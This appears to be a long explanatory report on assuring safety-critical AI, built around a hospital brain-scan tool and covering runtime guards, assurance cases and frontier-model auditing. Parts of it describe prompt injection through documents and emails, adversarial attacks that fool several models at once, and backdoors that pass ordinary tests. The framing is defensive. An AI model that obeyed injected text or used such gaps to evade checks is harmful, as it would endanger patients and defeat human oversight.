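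Documents can also mislead a model without containing any instructions. The Cipher Brief's article warns that when a system searches a collection of documents before answering, some of them may be out of date or poisoned. Even a model that never followed instructions found in documents would repeat a false dose if it relied on the page that listed it.

Official bodies and developers still consider prompt injection an unsolved problem. In their 2025 report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues describe the available defences as incomplete and advise designers to assume that an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), whose contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, lists defences against prompt injection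 among its research priorities. It leaves open whether a future kind of model could remove the weakness, but a hospital buying a system now cannot base its confidence on that possibility.

Defences that stop most attacks are still worth having, but a high success rate can make them seem safer than they are. If a filter stops 99% of malicious letters and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can practise on the same product may need to send only one letter.

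If an assistant reads outside text, the hospital's claim should therefore be about the worst the assistant could do under an attacker's control. If the assistant can only move patients up the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan, a malicious letter could delay other patients but not remove anyone's scan from the queue. If the assistant can also mark scans as read, the same letter could leave a bleed undiscovered.

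A water company might use an AI assistant to summarise emails from contractors. If the assistant can also adjust the pumps, anyone who can email the company may be able to control the pumps through the assistant. The company could deny the assistant access to the pump controls, or require an engineer to approve each change. The engineer would need to check the pressure readings and the original email, because an attacker who controls the assistant also controls its summary.

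## Designing the system so that it depends less on the model

If the water company gives its assistant no access to the pump controls, it no longer has to show that the assistant will resist every malicious email. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to AI systems in general. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers assume as little as possible about the model and get their confidence from the guards around it. Real designs usually combine this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to earn confidence in the model itself through better training data, testing and analysis.

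### Confidence in the model or in its guards

Guards are attractive because engineers can check them by established methods. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is close to the boundary, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, without anyone having to understand why the model steered that way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers don't need to verify the guard again when developers change the model. The hospital testing its brain-scan tool lacks this advantage, because each retraining makes its old test results less relevant.

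Simple guards are crude, which is the case for earning confidence in the model itself. Automatic emergency braking can act as a guard for a self-driving car, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side collisions at intersections. A guard that brakes hard at the last second can also cause trouble, while a model that recognises the hazard earlier can slow the car gently or change lanes.

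Bloomfield and Rushby want both because some guards need machine learning themselves. The aircraft's guard needs only a position, which a conventional instrument supplies, but a car's guard has to recognise other road users. If it uses the same list of objects as the driving model, both will miss a pedestrian who isn't on the list. The self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied has this weakness. Its emergency brake acts when the object detector, a neural network, finds an obstacle within a critical distance, so the brake can correct a badly planned path but not a failure to detect someone.

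Designers can sometimes simplify the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing a road, so it would not need a sophisticated model to perceive its surroundings. Where that is impossible, they recommend a guard that uses machine learning, backed by a cruder one that does not. Confidence in the system then rests mainly on the cruder guard. Evidence about the models still matters because it supports the more modest claim that the cruder guard will rarely have to act.

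### A backup controller that takes over at a limit

A common design has a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor watches the system's state and each command from the main controller. If a command would make the system unsafe, the backup replaces or changes it.

The difficulty is deciding when to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but nothing can now stop it from doing so. The guard has to act while the backup can still succeed. For a car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, the stopping distance is:

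d = v² / 2a

At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the guard takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres, so the guard has to act at least 31 metres from the wall. At each check, the guard lets the main controller's command through only if the car would still have room to stop afterwards.

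On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 56 metres. A guard set for dry roads would act 25 metres too late, even though its proof was correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee about a mathematical model of a vehicle fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently.

In the Simplex architecture, the backup takes over completely, but other guards make only the smallest change that keeps the system safe. Such a guard replaces the main controller's command u with a safe command u′ that minimizes ‖u′ − u‖. For example, if the model outputs a command for strong acceleration, the guard might allow gentle acceleration instead of braking hard.

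In the traditional Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets a neural controller take back control once it is safe, and retrains it while the system runs. The paper tests this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks commands during operation, which removes the need to prove in advance that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

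### Results from aircraft

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls its wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

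The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 saves and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system can prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths.

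A count of saves is good evidence that the system works in real emergencies. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. The count also leaves out needless activations. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, lists a design rule that the system should activate only when it has to. A system that took control during ordinary low flying could be dangerous, and pilots might switch it off.

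*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS, which guards a human pilot, contains no machine learning. Its record is still relevant to AI because engineers cannot verify a pilot any more than they can verify a neural network, and Auto GCAS does not depend on how the main controller works. However, the ground does not move, so it is much easier to guard against hitting it than hitting a pedestrian.

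Fewer tests have used other controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 of a guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomy software. The guard passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of difficult situations, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, in which guards kept a taxiing system safe despite defects in its neural network.

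A vehicle that is kept safe may still fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced random faults into a driving system's high-level commands and found that guarding only the vehicle's safety did not keep its mission correct. This difference is decisive for the brain-scan tool, which is safe only if it reads scans correctly. A simple program can detect that an aircraft is too low without being able to fly a mission, but a program that could detect every wrongly cleared scan would itself be an excellent bleed detector, and the hospital would use it in place of the tool.

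### Checking outputs and narrowing the conditions

The hospital can still catch some wrong answers with simple checks. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an automatic landing design that uses several. The neural network is used only to find the runway in the camera image. Conventional software then tracks the runway from image to image and calculates the aircraft's position. The system checks the network's confidence score, tests whether the detected shape is geometrically plausible, and compares the calculated position with satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing beam. The network might mistake a false runway painted on a field for a real one, but the paint would not change the radio beam, so the comparison could still reveal the error.

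For the brain-scan tool, conventional software could check that a scan has all its images and that the tool's scores do not jump wildly between neighbouring images. These checks would catch a damaged file, but not a faint bleed that the tool missed on an intact scan.

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the model operates. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a flight test in which a neural network would control one aircraft in formation with another. The flights would take place only by day, in clear weather, with two aircraft and no adversaries. An automatic guard would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. Each restriction removes hazards that the engineers would otherwise have to analyse, but also limits what a successful test can show.

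A restriction works only if something enforces it. The hospital could have software read the patient's age and the scanner's serial number from each file and send any scan outside the claim straight to a radiologist. This check needs no machine learning, but an intruder who can change the scan can probably change the age and serial number too.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the conditions further and giving each its own backup. In slow traffic, a car could use forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could use longer-range cameras with conventional image software and adjust its speed. Because each backup has a narrower job, it should raise fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly. Another component then has to recognise which conditions apply, and engineers need strong evidence that it does so correctly.

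### A safe state to fall back on

A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. A nuclear plant can shut down and a car can often pull over, but an aircraft has to land. Garmin's Autoland takes over when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that the system received its first certification in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded use in a real emergency, which succeeded. One success in one attempt is almost no statistical evidence, since a system that failed 90% of the time would have a 10% chance of the same result. Confidence in a rarely used backup therefore has to come from its design and from deliberate tests.

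Stopping can cause harm too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. If the brain-scan tool stops working in Use B, where nobody normally reads the scans it clears, radiologists have to read about 25 more scans a day. Unless the hospital keeps enough radiologists available to do this, stopping the tool is not a safe state. An attacker may even prefer to make the tool stop. Flooding the hospital with damaged files could trip the guard all day and delay every patient without fooling the model.

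### Why two checks can fail together

Adding a second model from another vendor, and clearing a scan only if both models find no bleeding, may not be enough for the hospital to reach the 0.1% miss rate for Use B. Suppose each model misses 5% of bleeds. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bleeds. If the second model misses 40% of the bleeds that the first missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%.

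| Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses | Bleeds that both miss | Patients a year, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 6 |
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 0.75 |
| 2% (needed for Use B) | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Independence is therefore not enough for Use B. The second model must catch at least 49 in 50 of the bleeds the first model misses, so it has to do better on those cases than on bleeds in general. That could happen if the two models had opposite weaknesses, such as one missing old bleeds and the other missing tiny fresh ones.

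Usually the opposite is more likely, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of bleeds are easy and each model misses 1% of them, while 10% are faint and each model misses 41%. Each model's overall miss rate is still 5%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

Even if the two models' errors are independent within each group, both models miss about 1.7% of all bleeds, nearly seven times the 0.25% that the simple multiplication gives. Almost all of the bleeds that both models miss are faint.

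Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million. They accept that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but see no feasible way to show that the components' failures are independent and no strong reason to believe they are. The hospital would have the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that the second model misses under 2% of the cases the first model misses, the hospital needs 149 such cases, and the second model must catch them all. The first model misses 15 cases a year, so this would take ten years, as long as the simple test of a single tool. The second model also adds false alarms. If each model independently flags 5% of the 9,700 healthy scans, false alarms rise from 485 to about 946.

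Adding sensors does not necessarily help either. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar and lidar (a laser sensor) had detected her in some form from 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensor data. Designers now use better methods, but nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for them.

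Nuclear plants use diversity more cautiously. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. The safety claim relies only on the shutdown system. The other two systems keep shutdowns rare, because shutdowns are expensive and disruptive. A self-driving car could work similarly. If its main model mistakes a solid obstacle for a cardboard box and the car is about to drive over it, an intermediate safety system could change lanes before the emergency brake has to act.

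### Attacks that defeat several checks

An attacker can create the overlap that the two vendors hoped to avoid. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar patterns, so an adversarial example prepared on one model often fools another, as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on alterations that they say "will disrupt any classifier".

Suppose an intruder alters scans so that the first model misses 90% of the bleeds in them, and the second model misses 80% of those same bleeds. Then 72% of altered bleeds get past both models, compared with 2% of ordinary ones. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Tests on ordinary scans can't reveal it, even if they show that the two models almost never fail together by chance. Testers have to prepare attacks on one model and try them on the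 other, then prepare attacks on both at once.

Two models can also fail together for a reason that lies outside them. Both vendors may have started from the same poisoned download, and both models receive scans over the same hospital network. If an intruder replaces a patient's scan with a healthy person's, even a perfect model would clear it. A useful second check would draw on something the intruder cannot reach through the network, such as a nurse's note that the patient is confused and vomiting.

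### The human reviewer as a guard

A radiologist can also see a bleed that both models miss, because an alteration that fools them can be too slight for her to notice. But this protection depends on her reading the scan herself. If she only glances at it because the tool did not flag it, the attack can make her miss the bleed too.

The earlier calculation for Use A, in which a radiologist reads every scan, counted only the harm from delay because it assumed that she would eventually find the 15 bleeds a year that the tool misses. If she misses 1% of them, she overlooks 0.15 a year. If the absence of a flag makes her less careful and she misses 10%, she overlooks 1.5. If every overlooked bleed causes harm, the extra 1.35 patients harmed each year are more than four times the 0.3 that the hospital decided to tolerate. The flags may also help her find bleeds that she would otherwise have missed,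 so the tool could reduce the total number of misses while making things worse for patients whose bleeds it doesn't flag.

Aviation has long experience of this problem. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning from a US safety committee for private and other non-airline flying that over-reliance on autopilot and declining skill in flying by hand can contribute to crashes into the ground. Auto GCAS prevents the same kind of crash in fighters, so automation can contribute to a kind of failure in one part of a system and guard against it in another.

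The hospital cannot find out how much radiologists rely on the tool by asking whether they trust it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 online participants 14 images each, along with an AI classifier's answers. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The classifier's only mistake was a false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. For a control group, it made no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

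The participants' trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by ending a session on a run of correct answers, so a hospital should be wary of judging a tool by a vendor's demonstration. The experiment is limited as evidence about radiologists because the participants were not professionals doing their own work, and a false alarm is a different mistake from a missed bleed. It also measured trust rather than whether people accepted a wrong answer, and the two can differ. Freel and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

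A direct test would use scans with bleeds that the tool is known to have missed. Radiologists would read them with or without the tool's answer, assigned at random, and the difference between the two miss rates would measure the effect of the wrong advice. Radiologists might still do better in the test than in ordinary work, where the tool leaves about 9,230 scans a year unflagged and only 15 of them, about 1 in 615, show a bleed. A radiologist who knows that the test is full of the tool's mistakes will look harder than one who has read hundreds of correctly cleared scans in a row. The hospital could get a more realistic figure by slipping old scans with missed bleeds into the normal queue, with the radiologists' agreement and safeguards to keep the scans out of patients' records. If the radiologists caught all of 29 such bleeds, the hospital could be 95% confident that they overlook fewer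 than 10% of the bleeds the tool misses.

Karen Feigh's experiment suggests one way to improve the figure. Feigh told the National Academies workshop that an AI system usually reads its sensors and makes a suggestion, which a person then approves or rejects. She argued that the person's job is often difficult and sometimes impossible, because deciding is only one stage in a longer process of understanding a situation. Her group didn't change the automated adviser's suggestions, but people who could see more of the information behind them got better at spotting the adviser's mistakes. How well people understood that information predicted their first judgement, their final decision and whether they ended up agreeing with the adviser.

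The proceedings give no sample size or effect size, so the experiment is a better reason to try the idea than to rely on it. The brain-scan tool's display could show which images the tool received and which part of the scan most affected its score. A radiologist who sees that four images near the top of the skull never reached the tool has a specific reason to ignore its answer and look there herself. The hospital could also ask her to record her own reading before the tool's answer appears. That would make her a more independent check, but she would have to give every scan her full attention, and the hospital would lose any reading time it had hoped to save.

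## Setting out the argument and having outsiders check it

The hospital now has many kinds of evidence about its brain-scan tool, including test results, reports of attempted attacks, and records of how radiologists use it. Someone still has to explain how the evidence supports a decision to use the tool. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific claim about a system holds under stated conditions. If the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

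### The parts of an assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assurance case as a hierarchy with one main claim at the top. The main claim is divided into subclaims, and these are divided further until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument as the rule that connects a claim to the evidence or subclaims beneath it. For example, "the tool missed 6 of 300 bleeds" is evidence, and "the tool will miss fewer than 5% of bleeds next year" is a claim. The argument has to justify treating 300 old scans as a good guide to next year's.

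The case also lists assumptions about the system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that identifying these assumptions is often among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering a system.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions from its passengers in ordinary language. The main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Supporting claims, divided by driving situation, such as overtaking or reversing, state that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The case also specifies that SimLingo runs in a simulator, with a camera as its sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians moving randomly, so even a perfect case would not show that SimLingo is safe on a real road.

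### AMLAS

A well-organised case can still leave out something important about machine learning, such as who labelled the data. In 2021 Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method to prevent such gaps, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages. At the end of each one, the developers fill in a template with their argument and evidence, and the completed templates together form the safety case for the model. For the brain-scan tool, the stages would go as follows:

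1. Scoping. The developers describe the system around the model, its operating conditions, and what the system needs from the model to be safe. Here, the queue needs the model to flag nearly all bleeds.
2. Safety requirements. They turn that need into requirements they can test. One covers performance, such as a miss rate below 5%. Others cover robustness, such as meeting the same limit when patients move or have metal clips in their heads.
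3. Data management. They state what the data must contain and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They divide it into scans for training, scans for their own tests, and scans for final verification, which the people building the model never see.
4. Model learning. They choose a type of model, train it, test it and record the reasons for their choices, including the threshold.
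5. Model verification. People who did not build the model check it against every requirement, using the scans kept for this purpose.
6. Model deployment. The developers connect the model to the hospital's queue and test the whole system in realistic situations, including ones where the model is wrong.

Developers often have to return to earlier stages. If verification shows that the model misses too many cases in patients with metal clips, they may need to collect more scans of such patients and retrain it.

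AMLAS starts from safety requirements that engineers have already set for the whole system, so a mistake in them can persist through all six stages. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote it mainly for supervised models that stop learning before anyone uses them. The brain-scan tool fits that description, but the method is harder to apply to a general language model, because its developers cannot list everything people will ask it to do.

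### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter approach, Assurance 2.0, in which the people writing a case must also record the known reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. They write each defeater next to the claim it challenges and investigate it. If they can't refute it with evidence, they have to change the system, weaken the claim, or keep the doubt in the case and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

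The goal is a case that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible, meaning that the people who wrote it have dealt with every doubt they could find and do not expect new information to reverse the decision. Collecting support is not enough to make a case indefeasible, so other people have to argue against it.

Assurance 2.0 also sets a standard for evidence, which should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Engineers can express this as a ratio, where E is the evidence and C is the claim:

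P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose the tool misses 6 of 300 bleeds. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) A tool with a true miss rate of 2% would do at least that well in 61% of such tests, while a tool with a rate of 5% would do so in only 0.7%. The first probability is about 90 times the second, so the result is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The same result is almost no evidence for the subclaim that nobody has planted a backdoor in the tool. A tool with a well-made backdoor would do just as well on ordinary scans, so the ratio for that subclaim is close to 1.

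### A short case for Use A

In Use A, the tool moves suspected bleeds up the queue and a radiologist still reads every scan. The main claim is that release 2.1 of the tool, with its threshold set at 0.3, will cause no more than 0.3 harms a year among adult patients over the next 12 months. The hospital supports this with four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy: the tool misses fewer than 5% of bleeds on the two current scanners | 6 misses among 300 bleeds, which the hospital labelled twice and used for only one test | Next year's patients resemble these 300 |
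| New scanners: the tool never ranks scans from other scanners or after a scanner update | A review of the routing program, which sent all 50 unfamiliar test files straight to a radiologist | Each file correctly names the scanner and its software version |
| Tampering: an intruder can at worst make a patient wait in the ordinary queue | Signatures on every scan, permissions that let the tool only reorder the queue, and a failed two-week attack by outside testers | The intruder does not control the scanner |
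| Human review: a radiologist reads every scan within four hours and overlooks no more bleeds than before | A year of queue records, and a test in which radiologists found all 29 old bleeds hidden in their normal work | Staffing stays the same |

The argument must include a reason why these four subclaims are enough. When the tool misses a bleed, the scan is ordinary, unfamiliar or altered by someone, and the first three subclaims cover these cases. The patient is then harmed only if the radiologist reads the scan too late or overlooks the bleed, which the subclaim on human review covers.

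A radiologist reviewing the case might object that the case ignores false alarms, which put healthy scans at the front of the queue and delay everyone behind them. The hospital records this objection and replies that the tool wrongly flags about 485 healthy scans a year, or one or two a day, which adds only minutes to anyone's wait.

She might also object that radiologists will look less carefully at scans without a flag. The hospital cannot yet answer this, because the 29 hidden bleeds are too few to rule out that radiologists overlook nearly 10% of the bleeds the tool misses. At that rate, the extra oversights would harm about 1.35 patients a year, more than the 0.3 the claim allows.

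The case therefore does not establish the whole claim. To show that they overlook fewer than 1% of the bleeds the tool misses, radiologists would have to find all of 299 hidden bleeds. The hospital would probably need to borrow many of those scans from other hospitals. Meanwhile, it could run a trial in which a second radiologist reads the roughly 25 unflagged scans a day without seeing the tool's answers. This would protect patients and produce some of the missing evidence.

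There is a good reason to run the trial. Delays harm about 6 patients a year without the tool, while delays and extra oversights together would harm about 1.65 with it, even if the doubt were fully justified. This suggests that abandoning the tool would be a mistake, although the hospital can't use the comparison to claim that it has met its target of 0.3.

### Why the case fails for Use B

In Use B, nobody reads the scans that the tool clears, so the tool must miss no more than 0.1% of bleeds. Most of the original case would no longer hold if a vendor resubmitted it with only the stated use changed.

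The accuracy result now counts against the claim. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.1% would miss 6 or more of 300 bleeds in fewer than one in a million such tests, so the hospital can be almost certain that this tool exceeds the limit and that more testing would confirm it.

The evidence about tampering has not changed, but it no longer supports the subclaim. The tool can now remove a scan from the queue, so the hospital has to rely on the signatures and on one two-week attack that failed. The evidence about human review is irrelevant because there is no review. Only the subclaim about new scanners is unaffected, because the routing program still sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist.

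Setting out the case makes these failures easy to find. A reader of a long report concluding that the tool was accurate, secure and supervised might not notice that all three conclusions depended on the radiologist.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed a military accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. He found that a careful safety case would have identified this danger, which had existed for decades. But the people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the case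 as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to the ministry.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, pointed out in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for the ways a system could cause harm.

Assurance 2.0 is partly a reply to this problem, since it requires the people writing a case to record doubts about it. But they can fill the case with doubts that are easy to answer. The hospital would do better to have a separate team try to refute the case, and to let that team delay the tool. Even an outside check can fail. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, for not doing its job properly. He still wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them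 much shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

Good writing can also hide weak evidence. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that AI systems produce fluent explanations whether or not they have a sound basis, and that people may accept these in place of evidence. Dykstra acknowledges that people will only ever partly understand such systems, but asks that someone take responsibility for each judgement, state the assumptions and remaining unknowns, and let others inspect the evidence. This applies to assurance cases because, as Yu and colleagues note, researchers have tried using language models to write both the cases and the objections to them. Using a model to suggest objections seems much safer, because a bad objection wastes a reviewer's time, while a bad argument may persuade a hospital to use an unsafe tool.

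Critics also object to putting a number on overall confidence. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each of its four subclaims. If its doubts are independent, it can be about 81% confident that all four are true. The figure would be 80% if only one subclaim could fail at a time, and 95% if they would all fail together. None of these figures allows for a fifth subclaim that nobody thought of. The 95% for tampering is also little more than a guess, because nobody has a representative sample of future intruders.

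In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found that these methods could give implausible results and that their inventors had usually supported them with a single convenient example. Bloomfield and Rushby still find rough numbers useful, for example in deciding where more evidence would help most, but they sensibly require reviewers to judge the argument sound first. The hospital can use statistics for the miss rate, for which it has 300 cases, and describe its doubts about tampering in words.

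The maker of a system usually supplies the evidence and can choose what to include, and sometimes nobody else can check it. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of successive models, a measure of how well they predict text, which it wants to use in setting safety thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The hospital can reduce selective reporting by agreeing with the vendor, before testing begins, on which results the case will include. But the vendor could still conceal a result, so someone independent has to check the evidence.

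### Safety cases for frontier models

Two papers helped introduce safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds. Developers can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that the controls around it are strong enough to stop it, that it will behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use such cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

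The argument from inability is the simplest. Lee and colleagues describe a template for it by Goemans and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. To argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, developers identify the tasks an attacker would need help with and test the model on similar ones. If the model fails easier versions of these tasks even when skilled testers try to get its best performance, it probably can't do the real ones. Once the model passes, this argument no longer holds, and developers have to show that their controls work or that the model behaves well, which is much harder.

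Lee and colleagues give several reasons why older safety cases fit such models poorly. Aircraft engineers specify what a part will do before they build it, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue only that the model is no worse than the existing system. And when a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without notice.

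Some developers have nevertheless adopted the idea. Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that reached certain danger thresholds, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and the developers' software rewards it for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

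Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would be responsible for the case, and this would count in their performance reviews. Staff would also write dissents in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. These rules address the Nimrod problem by giving people a reason to look for faults and the power to act on them, although the managers all work for the company that wants the model.

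The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the list of measures but doubted that carrying them all out would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, about relying on a list of risks. A developer can deal with every listed risk and still face one that nobody listed, and this is more likely when the system's abilities are new.

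On 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. That is a stronger commitment than an aspiration, but outsiders can judge how good the cases are only if someone independent reads them.

### Who checks, and what they can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. They propose that independent auditors examine non-public information, check the company's claims against it, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Financial auditors work in a similar way.

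What an auditor can find depends on their access. An auditor can measure the brain-scan tool's miss rate just by sending it scans, but needs the vendor's test records to find out whether the vendor tested 20 versions and reported only one. The auditor has to interview staff to find out whether they ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets with measures such as letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

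Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for favourable terms. For the most demanding audits, someone other than the company should pay.

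### Auditing one part and judging the whole

An auditor can do careful work on one component and still reach a false conclusion about the system. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose one auditor confirms that the brain-scan model gives accurate scores between 0 and 1. Another confirms that the queue software correctly flags any scan that scores above 30, because its programmers expected percentages. Both components pass their audits, but the combined system never flags a scan.

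*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the same problem in robots. Components verified separately can form an unsafe system if they rely on conflicting assumptions. For instance, a reliable motor controller will carry out a dangerous plan.

An auditor might test a frontier developer's public model thoroughly and find it safe while employees use a more capable version internally with fewer safeguards. The test would be accurate, but it would not show that the company's AI as a whole is safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, and to state what they have assumed about the parts they did not examine.

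### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes all the access granted at the levels below it. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
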